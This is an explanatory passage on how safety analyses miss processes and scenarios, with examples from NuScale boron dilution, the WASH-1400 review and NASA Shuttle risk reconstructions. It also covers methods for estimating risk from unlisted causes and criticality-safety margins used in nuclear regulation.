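Reactor designers dissolve boron in the cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons, which restrains the chain reaction. NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself in an accident without pumps. Valves let steam out of the reactor vessel into a surrounding steel containment, where it condenses on the cold wall and flows back. The steam leaves almost all the boron behind, so boron becomes concentrated in the core. The returning water contains very little boron and flows into the downcomer, the space around the core. If a large amount of this dilute water entered the core quickly, it could restart the chain reaction.

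A simplified balance shows how a calculation can miss this. Suppose the core and the downcomer hold equal amounts of water, each with 1,000 parts per million of boron. If condensed steam gradually replaces all the water in the downcomer and the boron collects in the core, the concentration rises to 2,000 in the core and falls to zero in the downcomer. The average is still 1,000, so a model that tracks only the average would show no change. Sampling the initial concentration between 900 and 1,100 would not reveal the separation either.

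The NRC's advisory committee raised the problem in March 2020, three years after the agency accepted NuScale's application for review. The safety case did not adequately address how the boron separates and where the dilute water could go. NuScale added holes to the riser, the vertical duct above the core, so that water containing boron could mix into the downcomer. In July the committee supported the design overall but warned that operators recovering from an accident could still drive dilute water into the core. The correction was a change to the hardware and a question about procedures, so it provides no temperature to compare with Duke's 114 °F.

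### Comparing the ways of finding omissions

Each way of finding an omission has its own weakness, which the cases illustrate.

| Method | What it is good at finding | Cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiments | Material behaviour under conditions that nobody had measured | Loss of conductivity, powdered fuel, chemical deposits | The people who run the code may not act on the results |
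| Operating events | Connections between parts of a plant that analysts study separately | Barsebäck | Something has to go wrong first |
| Independent review | Known processes that the analysts did not apply to their own design | Boron in the NuScale design, chemical deposits | Reviewers may share the analysts' training |
| Larger-scale tests | Processes that change with size or appear only in the complete system | Castle Bravo | Nobody can test a whole power plant this way |

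Independent review is the cheapest of the four methods and can happen before construction. NuScale could change its riser while it was still a design, whereas the owners of existing reactors had to replace strainers in working plants. But review works only if someone recognises the missing process, so the reviewers need different experience from the analysts.

Larger-scale tests can also show that a model was too pessimistic. Germany's Upper Plenum Test Facility reproduced part of a reactor vessel at full size. Emergency water reached the bottom of the vessel more easily there than expected from tests in small facilities, because steam rose on one side of the downcomer while water fell on the other. The small facilities had too little room for the two flows to separate. An omission found this way may justify less caution, so analysts should not assume that every missing process is a danger.

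The methods also complement each other. The Barsebäck incident showed that debris could block strainers within about an hour, but experiments were needed to learn how layers of fibre behave under other conditions. Experiments had established the fuel effect by the 1990s, but plants did not account for it until regulators made them.

### Omissions that somebody already knew about

Castle Bravo comes closest to an unknown unknown, but even there the neglected isotope was a known ingredient. In the reactor cases, people outside the analysis already knew much of what was relevant.

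The loss of conductivity is the clearest example. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) records that the field already considered this effect very important in March 1998, when specialists met at Cadarache in France for a seminar on fuel temperatures. That was eleven years before the NRC's first notice. Regulators had discussed blocked strainers for almost two decades before Barsebäck, although the chemical deposits were more of a surprise. Engineers had also studied how boiling and condensation separate boron in conventional reactors, and the NRC had opened a generic safety issue about it.

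Analysts can do much of the search for omissions by drawing on other people's work and knowledge. They can read recent experiments on the same materials, consult specialists in neighbouring fields such as chemistry, and check the safety issues that regulators have opened for other designs. "Nobody could have known" is therefore rarely a good excuse. A reviewer can ask for a list of every process that the analysis sets to zero, with the reason for each and the date somebody last checked it.

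The NRC tried to make such checks routine. When it approved PRIME, a newer fuel code from GE, it required a letter every five years identifying new data and showing whether they change the code's predictions or uncertainties. Clifford wanted similar conditions on future approvals. At the 2013 meeting, Armijo worried about endless paperwork over trivial results, and the consultant Graham Wallis feared that the requirement would discourage people from investigating at all. Another member, Michael Corradini, pointed out that early notice achieves little if the NRC takes years to approve a better model. An international review of the NRC had recommended an alternative, which was to let approvals expire after a fixed period.

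The objections concern cost and speed, and a threshold for significant changes could address most of them. It is harder to get around the fact that a five-year letter can include only what somebody has measured. The NRC's fuel specialists relied on the Halden reactor for all their measurements of fuel temperature inside an operating reactor, and it shut down permanently in 2018.

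## Estimating the risk from scenarios missing from the list

The total in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a sum over the listed accident sequences:

R_listed = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n

where f_i is the yearly frequency of sequence i, one of those that end in the harm. The real frequency also includes sequences that the list lacks, such as a clogged strainer that disables several pumps at once:

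R = R_listed + R_missing

Sampling the f_i leaves R_missing at zero in every run. Unlike a model discrepancy, which can have either sign, a missing accident sequence can only make the total too low. Pessimistic values for the listed sequences may offset the shortfall, but nobody can tell from the total whether they do.

### How the NRC treats an incomplete list

The NRC calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates contributors that analysts know about but have left out from contributors that nobody has identified. The March 2017 revision was the latest one listed when the NRC last updated the NUREG-1855 page in August 2026.

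Known omissions are common. A plant may have no analysis of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown, and there is no agreed way to model some effects, such as those of ageing or poor organisation. The licensee can add the missing item, change the application so that it no longer matters, or show that its effect is too small to change the decision.

Screening an item means showing that its risk is small enough to leave out. Sometimes a qualitative reason is enough. For example, an avalanche cannot hit a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, the analyst can start with a bounding calculation, such as one that assumes any fire in a room destroys everything in it and nobody puts it out. If the calculated risk is negligible, the analyst can drop the item. If not, the analyst tries a less pessimistic calculation or models the item properly. The guidance does not let an analyst drop a hazard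 merely because the plant was designed to withstand it, because the remaining risk might be too large to ignore.

A bounding calculation covers the worst *credible* outcome, which Drouin and colleagues define as one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. The bound can therefore miss outcomes that the experts all overlook. It also can be calculated only for contributors that someone has identified. For unidentified contributors, the guidance gives no estimate of R_missing and relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

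### The Lewis review

Completeness has been disputed since the first detailed PRA of nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). The NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis to assess the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing event trees and fault trees. The reviewers proposed a weaker test of whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to risk.

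The study did not fully pass this test, because the reviewers were unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total.

The reviewers could not say whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Missing accident sequences and a poor treatment of failures with a common cause lowered the estimate, but the study also raised it by giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers were certain only that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

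Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Where data were scarce, they recommended using it to map accident sequences without requiring a number for each one. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

The NRC disavowed the study's executive summary, but according to an NRC history, the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 rescued the study. Six months before the accident, the reviewers had complained that the NRC was neglecting small leaks, operating disturbances and human error, all of which the study had identified as important. All three contributed to the accident.

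### Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

A crude way to estimate R_missing is to compare a PRA's predictions with what happened afterwards. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett of NASA (2014), does this for reactors and spacecraft. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors had three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

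Three accidents is a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%. The comparison is also rough, because the study covered US reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Counting melted cores instead of accidents would raise the total to five, since three of them melted at Fukushima.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the excess to causes outside the study. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, which the study's probability of losing emergency cooling did not account for. At Chernobyl, operators took the kind of harmful actions that risk analyses did not cover. That leaves Fukushima as the only accident from a known risk, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's figure.

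Fukushima is a doubtful example of a missing scenario, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, which was protected against only about 6 metres, and flooded the emergency power supplies. Tsunamis were a known hazard on that coast, so in one sense the scenario was on the list and only its size was wrong. But an entry that covers tsunamis only up to 6 metres adds almost nothing to the total risk estimate, which has the same effect as leaving the scenario out.

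Correcting the height would have fixed only part of the problem. A flood that cuts the power to several reactors at once strains the staff and equipment they share, and a PRA that treats one reactor at a time doesn't include that sequence. If Fukushima counts as an omission too, all three accidents were missing from the analysis.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Space Shuttle provides better evidence, because NASA later recalculated the early risk using 30 years of experience. The forecasts below are from the longer version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues, and the last row shows the recalculated risk.

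| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more failure data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar analysis, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRA, after the second accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
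| 2011, for the first flight in 1981 | Full PRA applied to the original design | 1 in 12 |

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reconstructs the Shuttle's risk over the whole programme, during which it fell almost tenfold. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, by about 40% after the loss of Challenger in 1986 and by about 35% after the loss of Columbia in 2003. It also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, because more debris then struck the orbiter.

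Challenger was lost on the 25th space shuttle flight. If the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 12 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 12%, so the early successes were weak evidence of safety.

Benjamin and colleagues separated the missing part of the risk from the rest by removing from Hamlin's model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The full model's risk was about five times the reduced model's just before the 25th flight and about three times before the 87th. These ratios compare two versions of a later model, not a forecast with an outcome. The comparison assumes that a detailed PRA in the 1980s would have got everything else right, and it includes only the omissions that NASA eventually found.

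Engineers knew before the shuttle accidents that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. John Shannon, who managed the programme, was therefore too generous when he told Florida Today, in an interview reposted on collectSPACE, that "there was no way to know at the time". The 1983 estimate was within a factor of three of the reconstruction. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, reports that working engineers put the risk near 1 in 100 while managers put it near 1 in 100,000.

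According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA managers had also stopped risk analysis because Apollo's estimates were so alarming that they feared worrying the public. The Shuttle's designers then worked without risk analysis.

### NASA's allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues turned such histories into an allowance. If P_known is the loss probability from the PRA and m is the allowance ratio, then

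P_total = P_known × (1 + m)

The analyst chooses m by matching the new system to a description.

| m | Kind of system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent uses, with the risk no longer falling | Several launch vehicles after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | Delta rocket |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure with cost and schedule as important as safety, or heavy pressure and new technology but with safety first | Atlas rocket |
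| About 4 | Heavy time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, new technology, safety well behind schedule | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

Suppose the limit is 1 in 500 per flight and the PRA of a new spacecraft gives 1 in 1,000. With m = 4, the total is 1 in 200, which exceeds the limit. The design would meet the limit only if the PRA gave 1 in 2,500 or lower.

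The values of m are rough. Benjamin and colleagues report that nearly all of Delta's initial risk came from known causes, which would imply a ratio near 0 instead of 1. The rocket data also only compare early failure rates with later ones. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, against 7% in the long run, and some of that improvement came from fixing problems that engineers already knew about.

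A multiplier also produces a smaller allowance when the analysis is careless. An analyst who overlooks half the risk a good PRA would find reports 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the allowance is halved too. Benjamin and colleagues still prefer a multiplier because fixes for known risks often protect against unknown ones. After Columbia, for example, NASA inspected the orbiter in space for foam damage, and those inspections could also reveal damage from meteoroids. They concede that a narrow fix has no such benefit.

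The Shuttle estimates show how much the allowance depends on the PRA. Multiplying the 1982 estimate by 10, the largest factor in the table, gives 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, still far below the reconstructed 1 in 12. Multiplying the 1983 estimate by 5 gives 1 in 7, which is somewhat too high but much closer.

### A distribution for completeness

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, replace the fixed multiplier with a probability distribution. They add a branch called "unknown causes" to the fault tree, at the top and wherever else the analysts have an opinion about it. If known and unknown causes are independent, the total probability of failure is

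P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

where P_K comes from the listed causes and P_U from the unlisted ones. It follows that

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the listed causes give 10% and the total is 30%, unlisted causes account for 0.2/0.9, or about 22%.

P_T cannot come from the fault tree, so it has to come from experience with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli's example is that launch vehicles have historically never got much below one failure in 200, so a new one is unlikely to do better than one in 500. The calculation then goes as follows:

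1. The PRA gives a distribution for P_K. In their example it has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5%.
2. Experts give a prior distribution for P_T, from before they have seen the PRA. Here the mean is 30% and the standard deviation 10%.
3. Experts also give a distribution for the completeness factor C = P_K / P_T, the share of the total risk that the PRA found. Here the mean is 30% and the standard deviation 10%. Completeness is thus a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question with a probability attached.
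4. Bayes' theorem combines the three. A value of P_T gains weight if C × P_T is close to the PRA's result for plausible values of C.

With P_K fixed at 10% for simplicity, the updated mean of P_T is about 32%. An analyst who used the PRA alone would report 10%.

The completeness factor largely determines the answer. If the experts had believed that the PRA found about 90% of the risk, with a standard deviation of 6.5%, the same PRA and the same prior would give a total of about 12%. The fault tree provides no evidence for choosing between these beliefs. A reviewer should therefore ask for the result under several completeness distributions, and for the record of earlier PRAs that supports the analyst's choice.

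The method makes good use of operating experience. Ten uses without a failure would lower the mean from its prior value of 30% to 20%, because they make a common unknown cause less likely. They would hardly change a standard PRA, whose numbers come from data on components. But Everett and Dezfuli leave some of the mathematics unfinished. The distribution they work out for P_U assumes that P_U rises and falls exactly with P_K, as it might if both depended on the quality of safety management.

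### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Some hazards have no record of similar systems from which to estimate P_T. For example, before physicists switched on new particle colliders, they had to consider whether a collision could destroy the Earth. For such cases, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; published in the Journal of Risk Research in 2010) considers how likely the safety argument is to be wrong.

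Let X be the catastrophe. The argument is either sound or flawed, so X can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

A risk analysis provides only P(X | sound). Suppose it gives 10⁻⁹, the chance of a serious flaw is 10⁻³, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is 10⁻⁴. Then

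P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 100 times the model's result, and 99% of it comes from the second term. Refining the model until it gave 10⁻¹² would leave the answer at 10⁻⁷. The two new inputs matter far more, as the table shows with the model's result held at 10⁻⁹.

| Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Chance of a flaw 10⁻² | Chance of a flaw 10⁻³ | Chance of a flaw 10⁻⁴ |
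|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to have made a one-in-a-billion estimate too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, they accept that the error could go either way. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, their reasoning raises the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, and a reader who gives that reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should still end up near 10⁻⁷.

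The formula suits a single physical argument better than it suits a PRA. If "sound" means that the list of scenarios is complete, Lewis and colleagues have already ruled that out, so P(flawed) is 1 and the formula reduces to P(X) = P(X | flawed). The formula becomes useful again if "sound" means that the omitted scenarios add little risk, which is the test the reviewers proposed. A completeness factor is a more natural way to describe a list that is always incomplete.

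### Whether an unidentified event can have a probability

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, reject all numerical estimates of the risk from missing scenarios. They argue that an undiscovered way of failing has no measurable probability, so a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) cannot include it and will always underestimate the risk.

Their example is from the South Texas Project nuclear plant. In December 1995 a reactor there shut down automatically, and 3 of its 57 control rods stopped just short of the bottom of the core. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Kee helped study the problem, and investigators found that irradiated fuel assemblies were becoming prone to buckling, which nobody had recognised as a problem in that type of reactor. The shutdown was still safe because the design had enough margin to tolerate incompletely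 inserted rods.

Let F_t be what engineers know at time t, and let T be the moment when an event reveals an unknown weakness in the protections. F_t contains nothing about that weakness, so Wortman and Kee conclude that the probability of the protections failing at T, given F_t, is not well defined.

This conclusion is too strong. Wortman and Kee also assume that T is a random quantity with a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. In standard probability theory, an event defined by such a quantity has a conditional probability given any information, including information that does not settle whether the event will happen. For example, a forecaster can give a probability of rain tomorrow using today's weather data, even though the data do not settle whether it will rain.

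The practical objection still holds, because even if the probability exists, an analyst cannot get it from data on known failures or calculate it for a cause that nobody can describe. But an analyst can sometimes estimate the probability that *some* unlisted cause will occur. The 28% failure rate of early launches includes causes that nobody had listed beforehand. As a forecast for the first Shuttle flight, 28% would have been about 3.4 times the reconstructed risk, whereas the most pessimistic figure from 1982 was too low by a factor of more than 80. The comparison is rough, since not every failure to reach orbit kills a crew and some of those launches came after 1981.

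Wortman and Kee's warning carries more weight for a system with no such record, and they recommend safety margins and several layers of protection. But someone still has to decide how much margin is enough and whether to go ahead at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI risk with the Challenger decision, points out that rough and disputed expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to use these probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate.

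### Where the two probabilities could come from

To estimate P(flawed), Ord and colleagues look at how often scientific work turns out to be wrong. An analysis of a biomedical database found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a low estimate of serious error. But a flaw matters here only if it could hide a catastrophe, and most errors in medical papers have nothing to do with one.

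Another way to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed is to count its steps. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and it needed about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a larger risk.

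Independent arguments can reduce P(flawed), but any error they share limits the gain. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence: the black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and long-lived stars show that even stable, neutral ones would not be dangerous. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of the arguments.

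P(X | flawed) is harder to estimate. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests moving back towards the probability one would have given without the argument. If an election model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance and the model is broken, the estimate should move back towards 50%. A lottery ticket's one-in-a-billion chance needs no such correction, because one would start from that probability anyway.

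For reactors, an estimate of the risk from missing scenarios can start from the operating record. Suppose a new design has a calculated core-melt frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year and a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the analysis. If the historical rate of one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years applies when the analysis is flawed, the combined frequency is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 200 times the calculated one. A reviewer can dispute both the 10% chance and the historical rate, but both refer to past events.

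No such record exists for destroying the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. With a 10⁻³ chance that the argument for this figure is flawed, the total probability of disaster could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below about 10⁻³⁷.

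When nobody can estimate P(X | flawed), an analyst can work backwards from the acceptable risk to find how low it must be. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues took an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, which allows a probability of disaster of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 10⁻⁴, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming so low a value would need a substantive argument, and they did not find one in the safety report. Similarly, if a model gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, the limit is 10⁻⁶ and the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³, the analyst must show that the risk given a flaw is below about 1 in 1,000, which requires evidence from outside the model.

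## Keeping a safety margin for errors nobody has identified

An analyst can keep the calculated result some distance from the limit even when no outside evidence shows that an undiscovered flaw would be harmless. Retained conservatism is a pessimistic assumption or fixed margin that analysts deliberately keep to cover errors they have not quantified. Most nuclear safety analyses spread it over many assumptions, but specialists who prevent accidental chain reactions state part of it as a single number.

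### The criticality limit

Factories that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel keep uranium in tanks, drums and racks. If too much of it is too close together, or if water gets in the wrong place, a chain reaction can start and give nearby workers a lethal dose of radiation. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is exactly 1, when the system is called critical.

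Analysts calculate k for each arrangement of fuel and compare it with a limit. NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology*, from 2001, gives the formula:

limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − fixed margin

With illustrative numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The analyst runs the code on critical experiments, which are laboratory assemblies that experimenters adjusted until k was 1. If the calculated values average 0.995, the bias is −0.005, so the code makes fuel look slightly safer than it is.
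2. The bias is uncertain because the experiments are limited in number and imperfectly measured, and the calculated values scatter. The analyst subtracts 0.010 for this.
3. The analyst subtracts a fixed margin of 0.05.

The limit is 1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935. Most of these codes simulate random neutron histories, so each result also has a statistical error, and the analyst adds two standard deviations to the calculated k before comparing it with the limit. A tank with a calculated k of 0.930 passes at 0.932 if the standard deviation is 0.001, but fails at 0.936 if it is 0.003.

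If the code overestimates k on average, the bias is positive and the formula would raise the limit, to 0.950 for a bias of +0.010. The 2001 guide sets a positive bias to zero, which gives 0.940. FCSS ISG-10, staff guidance from June 2006 that accompanies NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities*, explains that credit for a positive bias would move the limit in the unsafe direction without a clear understanding of the change. For example, if the overestimate came from poor data on steel around the experiments, it would disappear for a tank with no steel near it.

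The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared in 2025, points out that an analyst can misjudge a negative bias as easily as a positive one. Closely matching experiments are the best protection in both cases. The US industry standard accepts credit for a positive bias when the experiments match that closely. The NRC generally has not accepted such credit, although its staff may consider it when the licensee knows what causes the bias.

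### What the fixed margin covers

In its 2006 guidance, the NRC describes the fixed margin as an allowance for errors in calculating k that are unknown, or hard to identify or quantify, beyond those already in the bias and its uncertainty. The industry also calls this allowance "arbitrary margin". The experiments cannot reproduce every combination of shape, material and neutron energy in a factory, and usually nobody knows the true k of a factory tank, so the code's error there remains an estimate.

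For low-enriched uranium, a margin of 0.05 has generally needed no detailed justification if the validation meets industry standards, the experiments resemble the factory's processes, and the materials are not new to the industry. The NRC accepts no margin below 0.02. It bases this minimum on experience with neutron data, which are generally uncertain by 1 to 2%, and with criticality codes, where errors found over the years have changed k by about the same amount. A 2005 notice, for example, warned of a possible error in how the code KENO V.a modelled geometry. In effect, the NRC uses the size of the errors already found to estimate the size of those still undiscovered.

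A licensee who wants a margin between 0.02 and 0.05 can argue on several grounds.

| Ground for a smaller margin | What the licensee has to show |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic modelling | The models overstate k by a dependable amount, beyond tolerances and process variations, for the life of the facility |
| Very similar experiments | The experiments nearly match the real fuel in shape, material and neutron energy |
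| Unusually thorough validation | The statistics are stricter than usual, or cover many subgroups of experiments |
| Low sensitivity | Errors in the neutron data would change k much less than in typical processes |
| Independent evidence | Experiments, handbooks or long experience show that the arrangement is subcritical |
| Abnormal conditions only | The smaller margin applies only to states that are unlikely to occur |

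Only pessimistic modelling can replace the fixed margin one for one. A plant whose models reliably overstate k by 0.03 could request a fixed margin of 0.02 and still have 0.05 in total. The reviewer has to use judgment for the other grounds. Software can help compare experiments with the real system by calculating a correlation between them. The NRC treats a correlation of 0.95 or more as very high similarity, and does not accept a value below 0.90 as evidence of high similarity.

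A finished fuel assembly is a good candidate for a small margin. Its shape is fixed, experiments exist with nearly the same pellets and spacing, and reactor experience shows that a single assembly under water is subcritical. Powders and solutions don't justify the same confidence because they can change form.

The NRC rejects statistical arguments for a particular margin. Some licensees had calculated the limit with two statistical formulas, one with the fixed margin and one without it, and called the margin adequate if the formula with the margin gave the lower limit. This shows only that the margin exceeds the statistical uncertainties in the other formula. An error that neither formula includes could still exceed the margin. Similarly, a reactor analyst cannot infer a code's structural error from the spread of 59 runs.

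The 2025 report adds a separate term to the formula to cover gaps the analyst knows about, such as a material in the tank that none of the experiments contained. Known gaps therefore don't use up the fixed margin, which remains available for what the NRC report calls "unanticipated issues". Whisper, a newer method from Los Alamos, divides the margin further and assigns 0.005 to undetected errors in the neutron transport code alone.

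### Pessimistic assumptions inside a BEPU analysis

Reactor accident analysis has no standard allowance for unknown errors. In best-estimate-plus-uncertainty (BEPU) analysis, the 95/95 limit may in principle reach the regulatory temperature, and most of the remaining protection comes from assumptions that analysts keep pessimistic even though the code is realistic. Analysts commonly make four such assumptions.

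| Assumption | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The worst break size | Nobody can predict how large a real break would be | An error in the code at that size |
| The worst single failure of emergency equipment | The loss of one pump, valve or power supply | One cause that disables several pumps |
| Operation at the edge of the permitted limits | Drift in power, temperature or water level, and instrument error | Operation outside the limits |
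| An allowance for a coarse spatial grid | Hot spots that the grid averages out | Hot spots larger than the allowance |

The lower temperature limit of 600 °C in the study by Yu and colleagues is an example of the last. Analysts can also choose a grid known to give high temperatures.

Each of these assumptions may happen to cover an unidentified error, although none is meant to. Suppose the assumed loss of a pump adds 150 °C to the calculated temperature, and the code lacks a process that would add 120 °C. The true temperature would be 30 °C below the calculated one in an accident where every pump worked, but 120 °C above it if a pump really failed. In the reactor that Yu and colleagues studied, both high-pressure injection trains work in about 96% of the cases they considered and only one works in about 4%. Assuming an equipment failure therefore provides this protection in most accidents,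 but not in those where the equipment really fails.

The choice of statistical method can also add some protection. Mendizábal Sanz notes that a regulator may see an advantage in a less efficient method, such as a limit from only 59 runs, on the assumption that it adds safety margin. But the size of that extra margin is unrelated to the size of the code's error.

### Layers of protection in the plant

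A margin in a calculated value protects against errors in the calculation but not against changes in the plant. Dry uranium powder can have a k far below 1 and still become critical once water gets in, while natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k close to 1 and never become critical. The 2006 guidance therefore separates the fixed margin from how well operators control the process. The 2001 guide had mixed the two, in an example that justifies a margin of 0.02 on the grounds that a half-inch change in a container's size alters k by 0.01.

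To guard against changes in the process, criticality specialists rely on the double contingency principle, which requires that a chain reaction be impossible unless at least two unlikely and independent changes occur. This is a small example of defence in depth, which places several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. In a power reactor, the cladding around the fuel holds in the radioactive material, emergency cooling protects the cladding, and a containment building holds back much of what escapes if the cooling fails. Emergency plans protect people outside the plant if the building leaks.

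Defence in depth puts a margin in the design instead of in the calculation. A containment building works the same way whether the fuel overheated because of a listed failure or a process missing from the code. At Three Mile Island, the containment held back nearly all the radioactive material after an accident that operators did not understand while it was happening.

The protection depends on the barriers failing for different reasons. Suppose an undiscovered error in the cooling analysis means that 1 accident in 100 melts the fuel, and that the containment fails independently in 1 melt out of 20. Then 1 accident in 2,000 causes a large release. If one melt in ten has a cause that also disables the containment, the figure becomes

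0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00145

or about 1 in 690, nearly three times as many. Fukushima was an accident of the dangerous kind, because the flood that stopped the cooling also cut the power that operators needed to protect the containments.

Engineers picture the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Serghiuta and Tholammakkil (2019), in *Challenges in Application of BEPU for Risk Evaluations*, use this picture to work out how often a reactor's shutdown systems may reasonably fail to do their job. They list the completeness of the models among the main difficulties. Barriers reduce the harm from an incomplete model, but quantifying that reduction requires another model of how the barriers fail.

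### Sizing an allowance from past errors

Past errors provide some evidence of how large the margin should be. A much better measurement made years later shows how far off a published value was, relative to its stated uncertainty. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, collected 340 pairs of earlier and later values from particle and nuclear physics. The 1961 value for the mass of the electron, for example, was 3.3 stated standard deviations from the 1990 value.

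Shlyakhter found that 15 to 30% of the old values were off by more than 2 standard deviations, and about 5% by more than 4. If the stated uncertainties had been right and the errors normally distributed, those shares would have been about 5% and less than 0.01%. Repeat measurements of uranium in soil around a former factory in Ohio showed a similar pattern.

Shlyakhter turned this record into a factor for widening an uncertainty interval:

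1. Let Δ be the stated standard deviation, Δ′ the true one, and t = Δ′/Δ.
2. Experts are mostly overconfident, so assume that t is at least 1. Let the excess t − 1 follow the upper half of a normal distribution whose width is u. If u is 0, the stated uncertainty was right.
3. For a given t, the error exceeds x stated standard deviations with probability erfc(x / (t√2)). Averaging over t gives

S(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) erfc(x / (t√2)) dt

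with f(t) = √(2/π) (1/u) exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²)

4. Choose the u that best matches the past errors, set S(x) to 0.05 and solve for x.

For physical measurements, u is about 1 and the solution is x = 3.8. A normal distribution would give 1.96, so a 95% interval has to be about 1.9 times as wide (3.8/1.96). For larger errors, Shlyakhter gives the approximation S(x) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)). S(x) falls much more slowly than it would for a normal distribution, because a large error usually comes from a case where the stated uncertainty was far too small.

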